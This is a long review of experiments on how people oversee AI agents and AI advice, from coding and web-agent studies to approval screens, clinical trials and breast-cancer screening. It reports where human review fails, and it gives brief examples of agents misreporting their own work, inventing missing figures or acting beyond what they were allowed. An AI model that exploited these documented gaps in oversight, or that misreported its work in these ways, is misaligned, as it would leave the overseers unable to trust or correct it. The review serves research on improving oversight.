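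More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though these figures are rough because the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that employers should choose overseers for their knowledge of the task rather than their experience with the tools.

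The catch rate rose from 27.8% in the first round of three tasks to 51.4% in the second. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, and one participant later said that this had made them suspect a trap. In the second round, participants did extra checks about as often as before, but chose them better. Practice may also have helped. Few overseers get such prompt feedback at work, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide to ordinary conditions. Even that figure may be too high, because one task in three had a silent defect and people tend to miss more defects when defects are rarer (the prevalence effect).

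A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 50% of silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure (12 of 24), but only 9.1% when the agent had done one correct task in between (1 of 11). The second figure comes from just six people. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, the rate should fall back to about 39%, which was the rate for silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. Chance or differences between the tasks probably explain some of the drop.

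### Reading the record afterwards

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's standard display shows a "trace", a list of its planned steps and actions with summaries and screenshots.

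In the first study, participants could edit the agent's plan, watch it work and take over the browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

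The researchers then tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so these figures can't establish which format is best. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because it makes the plan easy to follow without showing whether each step worked.

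For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace, and compared it with the standard display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
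| Average confidence (1–7) when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants reviewed faster and more confidently with the new interface, but not meaningfully more accurately. Judging from the published averages, they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two correct answers with the standard interface and none with the new one. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate improvement. Still, an organisation that judged the new interface by speed or users' confidence would have overrated it.

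The eight machine-learning researchers had a harder task, described in *DiscoveryAgent*, a 2026 paper on a research agent of the same name. They had an hour to look for planted errors in a research paper the agent had written. Four of them had only the paper and the code, and together they found one error. The other four also had saved records of the agent's work and an AI assistant for searching them, and they found an average of 3.5 errors each. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the records from that of the assistant. Only 14 of the 33 problems the second group reported matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been genuine, unplanted errors.

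Records from real laboratory work suggest that correcting errors is often a joint effort. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) followed one scientist who directed a team of agents through three sets of measurements. Between 59% and 68% of the error corrections involved more than one participant. But those participants could all be agents, and nobody knows how many errors went undetected, so the figures don't measure the share of errors the scientist caught.

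### Approving one action at a time

An action can look harmless because the reason to refuse it comes from several steps earlier. Suppose a recruiter tells an agent not to share candidates' health information with hiring managers. The agent copies requests for disability adjustments into a spreadsheet called "shortlist", then asks for permission to send it to a hiring manager. The file name and recipient look fine, and the recruiter can see the reason to refuse only in the file's history.

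Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested cases like this in office work. Eighty unpaid volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. The researchers compared four approval screens, with 20 people using each.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
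|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising it better may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the difference between the last two screens could range from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When violations depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these screens. The statements of consequences were always correct in this experiment, but the software meant to produce them recognised 89% of violations when Hossain and colleagues tested it, so in real use some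 warnings would be missing.

The extra information made reviewers better at telling safe from unsafe requests, but also more likely to refuse requests overall. If approving an unsafe request and refusing a safe one count as equally bad, review lowers the error rate only when more than about 15 or 16% of requests are unsafe, and this threshold is almost the same for all four screens. A leaked health record is usually far worse than a delayed email, so an employer could reasonably use the fuller screens even when a much smaller share of requests is unsafe. It should still expect reviewers to refuse some safe requests.

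Many real approval prompts resemble the first screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of reported file damage by agents, describes prompts that show a command without its effect on the user's files.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven, such as reading private messages, went beyond the request. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the request, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

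Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a user might well welcome. Excluding this action lowers the approval rate to 32%.

Another group first set their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the assistant asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 66.8% of them. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than the people who decided on each action individually, yet felt just as much in control. Yan could not establish why. Part of the group joined after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

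### Plans, checkpoints and interruptions

There is little direct evidence on whether approving a plan leads to better oversight. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had people edit an agent's plan for everyday tasks such as travel planning and currency transactions, then follow its execution step by step. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the experiment found that involving people in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old.

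The aquarium task suggests one reason plan approval isn't enough. The plan could reasonably include finding the ticket prices, and the problem arose only when the agent couldn't find one and made up an estimate. In hiring, a recruiter can remove an unfair selection criterion from a plan, but can't foresee every assumption the agent will make when a register is offline.

Checkpoints during the task could catch such assumptions earlier. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when an agent should pause for confirmation to save the most time. If each step has an 87.5% chance of being right, as in their shopping task, an eight-step run is free of errors only

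$$0.875^8 \approx 34\%$$

of the time, compared with about 59% for a four-step run. Checking more often means less work to redo after an error, but each check takes time. Their model weighs these costs for every possible checkpoint, using the agent's error rate and the time people need to check, find the faulty step and repeat the work.

The researchers tested the resulting schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent. The schedule reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with a single check at the end. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, saved almost none when it came in the middle, and slightly increased the time when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints.

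The experiment measured time rather than missed errors, and in the model, people eventually find and fix every error. In the coding experiment, programmers without a checkpoint schedule missed most of the silent defects, so the actual time savings could be smaller. Someone who approves a faulty step at a checkpoint may also not check it again later.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how people interrupt an agent on websites designed to manipulate their users, for example with boxes ticked in advance. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings, which they could pause or abandon, of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone in ten of the 16 types of task, equally often in four and less often in two.

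The agent was probably responsible for much of this success. In a separate test without overseers, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Overseers fell for those five most often. On four of them, overseers still did better than people working alone, partly because they abandoned a task when something looked odd, which protects the user but leaves the task undone.

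Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." A recruiter who follows an agent through its shortlisted files could similarly overlook candidates whose files it never opened.

### Difficulties that single answers do not have

Overseers of a multi-step task often have to rely on the agent's own account of what happened. In one Magentic-UI task, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping basket. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two. The project's newer interface could make such errors more convincing, because it marked a requirement as met even if the trace was wrong about the agent having met it.

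One remedy is to show overseers a record that the agent did not write. Hossain and colleagues designed approval screens that use a separate recorder for this reason. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, a 2026 experiment with AI reviewers rather than clinicians, recommends giving reviewers the actual responses from the patient record system instead of only the agent's answer or reasoning. None of these studies compared how well people catch the same error when given a true or a false account of it, so the harm done by false accounts remains unmeasured.

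The timing of review matters more when nobody can undo an action. Zhou and colleagues treat an error as something that takes time to redo, which works for a shopping basket but not for a rejection email. The agent should pause before an irreversible action, even if that slows the task. But people may not be especially careful at that point. In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people who had to approve every action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, the same number that let it buy travel insurance for $12. The timesheet was fictional, and people might hesitate longer over their own files.

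Bias can also arise in the steps an agent takes rather than in the reasons it gives for a decision. A hiring agent might search a second time when it can't find a German qualification, but give up after one search when the qualification is foreign. Its stated reason for each rejection, that it could not confirm the qualification, would still be true. To test whether recruiters notice, researchers could plant this difference in a large set of application files, then give some recruiters the search logs for whole groups of candidates and others only the individual files.

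## Experiments on improving human review

A 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 comparisons of people working with AI against people or AI working alone. Most came from experiments with AI that predicts or classifies rather than writes. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average person with AI above about 70% of those without. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

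When a human-AI combination does worse than the better of the two alone, either people's changes did more harm than good (if the AI was better) or the AI misled them (if people were better). The 2024 analysis found that combinations outperformed both people and AI alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, but there will be fewer such tasks as AI improves.

These averages combine experiments with very different results, and they mix speed, accuracy and creative quality. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. The averages also don't separate caught errors from false overrides, which is a bigger problem for an employer choosing a remedy.

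### Help that made people repeat the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues did measure the two separately. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 safety-related questions, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. At least three raters answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer. Without help, the raters got 62.5% of the questions right and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%. Someone who always knew whether to believe the raters or Sonnet would have got 78.0% right.

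The researchers then tried two ways of helping raters. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's model Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table compares raters' answers with those of the model that helped them. The middle column is calculated from the published figures.

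| | Right when the AI is wrong | Wrong when the AI is right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 24% | 62.5% |
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 16% | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 22% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 21.8% | 11% | 64.5% |

If the person's answer is final, the first column is the catch rate and the second is the false override rate. Both forms of help cut the catch rate by 40% or more. They also reduced false overrides, so overall accuracy barely changed, and an organisation that looked only at the last column would conclude that the subtasks had helped. But people did better without the subtasks if a missed error does more than about 1.4 times as much damage as a false override.

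The results also differed by task. On 120 questions about bias and fairness, both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. Of all the sets, this was the one where the AI most clearly got right what people alone got wrong, so people could improve just by following it. On one set of factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assisting model had no web search for these questions, but the version in the table's comparison did, so the suggestions were probably worse than the table implies. People's recognition of unsafe agent plans fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the three answers and 84.9% with the subtasks.

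Raters who chose from the three answers seldom corrected Sonnet's errors, even though a better answer was often on the list. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time in a set about deception and 16% in a set of conversations. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they probably found its reasons for that answer the most convincing. The subtasks failed because Gemini left raters little to do. In a set about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the subtasks beforehand, and in 86.5% of sessions the rater had nothing to answer.

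The raters were not experts in the subjects, and a recruiter or physician might keep more of their own correct answers. Shi and colleagues describe the comparisons between conditions as observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change. Each form of help used a different model, so the comparison cannot establish whether subtasks are better than lists.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

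Reviewers who see an AI's answer may repeat its mistakes. One remedy is to have them record their own answer first, which is a type of cognitive forcing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view became noticeably more likely to defer to it, especially when it came with an explanation. This gives some reason to expect that answering first would reduce deference, but that is an improvement only when the AI is wrong.

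Schlicker and colleagues tested the remedy in a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them mentioned without being asked that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

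Physicians who recorded their own judgement first were no more accurate overall. In the last block they did worse, with 52% correct against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so these figures are also roughly the rates at which physicians caught its errors. With so few physicians, the gap could be due to chance, and the last block was unusual because the sounds and the visual display were deliberately made to contradict each other. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly. The study is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it casts doubt on the technique as a dependable safeguard. A first judgement only helps physicians who stick to it, and most of these physicians hadn't noticed any reason to stick to theirs.

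A larger trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), found little difference between the two orders. Seventy American physicians were given written cases. Some saw the AI's assessment first and others wrote their own first. In both groups the AI, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, then produced a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis. Average scores were 85% with the AI first and 82% with the physician first, but the true difference could plausibly be between about 8 points in favour of the AI going first and 2 points against. Physicians with ordinary reference material scored 75%.

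On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored significantly higher than those who judged first, by 8.9 points. This is weak evidence against judging first, because the AI alone scored 87%, far more than the physicians without it, so deferring to it generally helped. The trial used the AI's ordinary output rather than seeded errors and doesn't report how often physicians caught its mistakes. When physicians went first, their answers on diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's assessment and got worse in 8%.

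When the physician went first, their opinion also influenced the AI. The system received the physician's three diagnoses along with the case, and its answer included all three in 48% of a sample of 58 cases. When the AI went first, all three matched in only 3% of cases. The AI's agreement may therefore reflect the physician's own opinion. In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) suggests that hospitals ask for a demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an impression before either sees the other's. In the trainee scheme, the recruiter would keep their notes out of the agent's files until it had finished its summaries.

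### Arguments for both answers, and help with research

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried to help people judge answers in fields they didn't know. They gave 192 online participants difficult questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the researchers told participants that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it, and the other half went straight to the discussion.

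Reading both sides made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a one-point loss in accuracy on its correct answers cancels a three-point gain on its errors. Showing people both sides could still be worthwhile where missed errors do serious harm. It also addresses a problem from the Anthropic trial, where the agent argued for only one of two defensible options.

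This result and the one from the experiment in which three possible answers lowered the catch rate could both hold, because the studies made different comparisons. Recchia and colleagues compared two groups that both talked to the model, whereas Shi and colleagues compared people who had the model's suggestions with people who had none. AI help may generally make people miss more of the AI's errors, while hearing the other side helps them catch some of the errors they would otherwise miss.

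In a second experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. Half also received structured guidance from the same model on how to research and evaluate its claims. The guidance did not help overall. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, possibly because people search for what the answer has already told them. A recruiter who searches for "employment gap 2021" because the agent's summary mentions a gap that year is not very likely to discover that the agent misread the date.

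The same paper reanalyses an earlier, more optimistic experiment, in which people who talked to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were significantly less likely to be right. People may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, which requires no skill at finding the model's mistakes. That strategy helps only while people can answer questions the model gets wrong, so its benefit should shrink as models improve.

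### Feedback and training

Most experiments give people little chance to learn when an AI is unreliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies gave feedback in any condition.

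Feedback mattered most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. With both, they scored 0.30 above it, though this estimate comes from 24 comparisons and is compatible with no gain. An explanation may be persuasive whether or not the answer is right, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. However, none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

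People also did better with feedback in two experiments described earlier. The programmers supervising a coding agent caught more silent defects after they saw how their first solutions had performed. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation were much less likely to follow a model that always misled them.

Many overseers get no such feedback at work. Seeded errors could provide it, because the employer knows where they are and can tell the recruiter the same day which ones they missed. The seeded errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, or the recruiter would learn to spot the wrong kinds of error, and someone would have to remove them before they affected a candidate. This use of seeded errors is promising because there is evidence that feedback helps, but that evidence comes from experiments on ordinary tasks, not from workplaces that seeded errors for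 training.

A course about AI is no substitute for such practice. All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate an AI's answers. Bihorac reports that the 44 physicians each worked through six cases, and that half of them received advice with planted errors in three of the cases. In one, the AI suggested the wrong nerve disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never received. Physicians given the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given only accurate advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had accurate advice, the first group averaged only about 62% on the three with errors. Since all the physicians took the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

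The kind of AI used in training may matter too. Bihorac describes a study of 389 medical students in China, some of whom started with an AI that asked about their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 24.6% of these students correctly diagnosed a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask an AI for answers from the start and 9% of those who had no AI. The result comes from a single case, and the students were diagnosing patients rather than reviewing an AI, but review depends on the same knowledge.

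### Accountability, time and a second reviewer

Holding reviewers responsible for the outcome might make them more careful, or just more anxious to agree with the AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who reject an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Doctors who know this have a reason to override the AI less often, which would reduce both false overrides and the number of errors caught. For accountability to raise the catch rate, an organisation would have to hold reviewers responsible for wrongly accepting output as well as for wrongly rejecting it.

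Extra time alone doesn't seem to help much. Shi and colleagues found that raters with help sometimes took substantially longer without becoming more accurate. That fits the experiment with the coding agent, where many people did extra checks unrelated to the defect. A minimum reading time might stop recruiters from approving files unread, but they still might not know to look at the search log.

A second reviewer is useful to the extent that they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewers each catch 40% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs, independently of each other, and either can change the output. Together they catch

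$$1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$$

of the errors, and their false override rate is just under 4%. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the second reviewer lowers the final error rate from 7.8% to 7.2%. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, the second reviewer raises it from 3.2% to 4.6%.

Real reviewers won't be independent if both have read the same AI summary, because AI help makes people's errors more like the AI's. It would be better for one recruiter to read the summary and the other only the CV. Majority voting is riskier when errors are rare, as the experiment with students sorting blood cells showed.

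### Withholding advice and warning of bias

An AI that gives advice only in some cases leaves the reviewer with less to evaluate. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to such an AI in a series of personal finance decisions. One group received advice on every decision. The other group knew that the AI advised selectively, and the researchers randomly chose which decisions it gave them no advice on.

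People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the AI's advice when it didn't advise every time, while others tended to accept less. The first group apparently found it tiring to keep comparing the AI's view with their own. When the AI advised every time, they accepted less of its advice as the session went on, even though all of it was appropriate.

The experiment included no bad advice, so it could not measure the catch rate. Its results suggest that selective advice could reduce false overrides by people who feel like experts, whether or not they are. Exploratory results also suggest that their decisions became more accurate. But people who become more willing to accept good advice may also accept more of the bad. A real system would also withhold its most doubtful answers rather than random ones. The remaining errors would be rarer and more confidently worded,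 which would make them harder to catch.

The equivalent measure against bias is to warn reviewers about it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, discussed earlier, reports an experiment in which 48 non-experts decided whether to grant prisoners parole. The researchers gave the same criminal histories to men and women and to Black and white prisoners, so differences in their records couldn't explain any difference in treatment. Each participant made decisions under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and a display of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Participants showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity with the display than when they decided alone.

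Much of that improvement may be due to the recommendations, since adding the display made decisions only marginally fairer than the same kind of recommendations alone. More importantly, the researchers had balanced the recommendations and generated the displayed bias figures at random. The experiment shows that people may treat groups more equally themselves when reminded of bias. It did not test whether they could use an accurate warning to correct a biased AI. A useful display for the recruiter would show the agent's real selection rates for women and men.

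### Explicit checklists

Reviewers can miss some errors if they don't know the rule that the agent broke. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put AI agents into 100 simulated workdays with simulated colleagues. In one, the agent stood in for a television programming director and offered an advertiser a new slot by email before the sales manager had approved it. The email reads well, and only a reviewer who has seen the relevant clause in the advertiser's contract would notice the problem.

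The researchers wrote 566 checks for these workdays, each stating one thing the agent must or must not do. When they asked five AI models to grade the agents' work without the checks, four missed more than half of the failed runs. Because the graders were models, this result doesn't show how many failures people would miss. But a person who hasn't read the contract has the same difficulty, and a checklist would at least tell them to ask for the approval.

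The evidence from human reviewers is less encouraging. In the Magentic-UI experiments, showing reviewers a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions did not make them meaningfully more accurate. But software generated that list and could get it wrong. A checklist that a person writes in advance avoids this problem, though it covers only the mistakes that person foresaw.

An organisation can test a checklist before relying on it. For each workday, Barres and colleagues wrote one correct version that had to pass every check, and about seven deliberately wrong versions that each had to fail the checks written for it. For the trainee scheme, the employer could put unfinished register searches in a few files and see whether checking the line "register search completed" reveals them.

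Their results also suggest what to put on the list. The agents passed 92.8% of the checks that were technically difficult but only 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness towards other people. Letting the models reason for longer reduced failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. A recruiter with limited time should probably spend less of it checking the agent's spreadsheets and more checking what it has promised, disclosed or decided without permission.

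### Sending only suspect cases to people

The earlier calculation of the reviewing time a filter can save assumed that the filter picks out doubtful cases well. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between the AI's answer and the person's, mostly based on how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the method that did best in each test was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the better of the two, AI or person.

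The main difficulty is that the AI's confidence is a poor guide to its errors. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct answer 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, where chance would give 50%. Converting the scores into more realistic probabilities didn't solve this, because confidently wrong answers still ranked near the top for confidence.

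The earlier example shows what 73% means in practice. The system produces 1,000 outputs a day, 20 of them wrong, and the assumed filter found 14 of those errors by flagging 100 outputs. If the scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, a filter as good as Sonnet's confidence has to flag about 373 outputs to find 14 errors. Reviewers would then get roughly 26 false alarms for every real error and spend almost 19 hours reviewing instead of five.

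Reviewing the false alarms also creates new errors. An overseer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs would correct between five and six of the 14 errors and spoil about seven of the 359 false alarms. That would leave slightly more than 20 wrong outputs by the end of the day, which is more than with no review. The researchers chose questions that are hard for models, so a filter may do better on routine work. But an organisation should measure how well its filter separates right from wrong outputs before it reduces the number that people review.

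Some methods that use the content of the question recovered more of the cases in which only the person was right, but they also replaced more of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones. Help can skew the filter's choices as well as the reviewer's judgment. People who worked with Gemini's subtasks were more confident, so the filter chose their answers more often, but accuracy did not improve.

### Automated checking without people

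If people add so little on average, an organisation might let a second AI do the checking. It doesn't tire, and it can read all 2,000 applications and compare the results for women and men. It can also apply a clear rule better than a person. The software that Hossain and colleagues built to warn reviewers recognised 89% of violations in its own test, while people with the most informative screen stopped about 76% of the unsafe requests. The two figures come from different sets of cases, so the comparison is rough.

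Without a clear rule, automated checkers, like people, miss errors and reject correct work. Most of the graders in *CoworkerBench* missed more than half of the failures, and one model that Chen and colleagues tested rejected most of the correct answers. When a checker rejects that much good work, somebody has to review it again.

A second AI is also more likely than a person to share the first one's mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly errors coincided on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (both always fail together). Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, while people and a model scored 0.41. Someone who always chose the better of the two models' answers would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.1 to 79.1% for a model and a group of people. This is the best argument for keeping human reviewers even where they are no more accurate than the AI, but it applies only if they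 judge without the AI's help, because their errors overlapped more with the AI's when they had it.

Review work is probably best divided between programs and people by type of check. A program can confirm that a court decision exists or that a register search returned a result, and should do so for every case. *CoworkerBench* applies the same principle to its own AI judge, which has to quote evidence for each verdict while ordinary code checks that the quotation exists. People are more useful for judging whether a selection criterion is justified or what an agent should have left unsaid.

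### The remedies compared

A good remedy raises the catch rate without raising false overrides as much. Only the experiment by Shi and colleagues measured both, and the two remedies it tested lowered the catch rate. The other experiments measured only one of these outcomes, or only overall performance.

| Remedy | Who took part | Effect on catch rate | Effect on false overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
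| Three possible answers with reasons | Online raters | Fell from 37% to 21% | Fell from 24% to 16% |
| Subtasks, partly filled in by the AI | Online raters | Fell from 36% to 22% | Fell from 22% to 11% |
| Judging first, heart sounds | 48 physicians | 52%, against 65% with the AI first | Unknown; no gain in overall accuracy |
| Judging first, written cases | 70 physicians | Unknown; no significant difference in overall score | Unknown |
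| Arguments for both answers | 192 online participants | Rose | Unknown; no gain in overall accuracy |
| Research guidance from the AI | Online participants | No overall advantage | No overall advantage |
| Feedback on results | Participants in 74 earlier studies | Unknown; better joint results, mainly with explanations | Unknown |
| Advice only in some cases | People making financial decisions online | Unknown; all advice was appropriate | Probably fell among those who felt expert |
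| Display of the AI's supposed bias | 48 non-experts | Unknown; people's own decisions became fairer | Unknown |
| Explicit checks | AI graders only | Four of five missed most failures without them | Unknown |
| Sending doubtful cases to people | Online raters and AI models | Depends on the filter | On average, 0.3 points less accurate overall than the better source alone |

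## Clinical trials of divided work

Sending only doubtful cases to people works if there is a reliable way to identify them. The language models' confidence scores were a poor guide in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, but a different kind of AI identifies doubtful cases well in breast cancer screening. Screening is also a good place to measure oversight, because doctors later learn which women had cancer and can count mistakes that nobody noticed at the time.

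### How the Swedish screening trial divided the reading

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read the images. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

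1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with a score of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and the second can see the first one's verdict.
3. The radiologists know the score. They read the images without any AI marks, and if the score is 8 or higher, they look again with marks on the areas the AI found suspicious.
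4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. They can take a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and the AI never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening, gives the results by score:

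| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of examinations with the top score contained 85% of the cancers found. The score therefore did better than the filter in the earlier calculation of reviewing time, which found 70% of the errors in 10% of the outputs. The table may slightly overstate the score's accuracy, because radiologists who knew an image had a low score may have missed cancers in it.

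The radiologists often overruled the AI. They were told to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 189 of these 490 women. Of those they recalled, 136 had cancer.

### More cancers found, but perhaps not fewer missed

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers, recalls and workload for all participants. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the final results after two years. The false alarms in the table are the recalls minus the cancers found.

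| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers per woman screened than those without it, with seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The increase in cancers found is very unlikely to be due to chance.

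Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Some grew after the screening, but others were already visible on the images. Their rate was 12% lower with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the difference as a reduction due to AI. The trial did rule out an increase of more than 20%, which was its aim.

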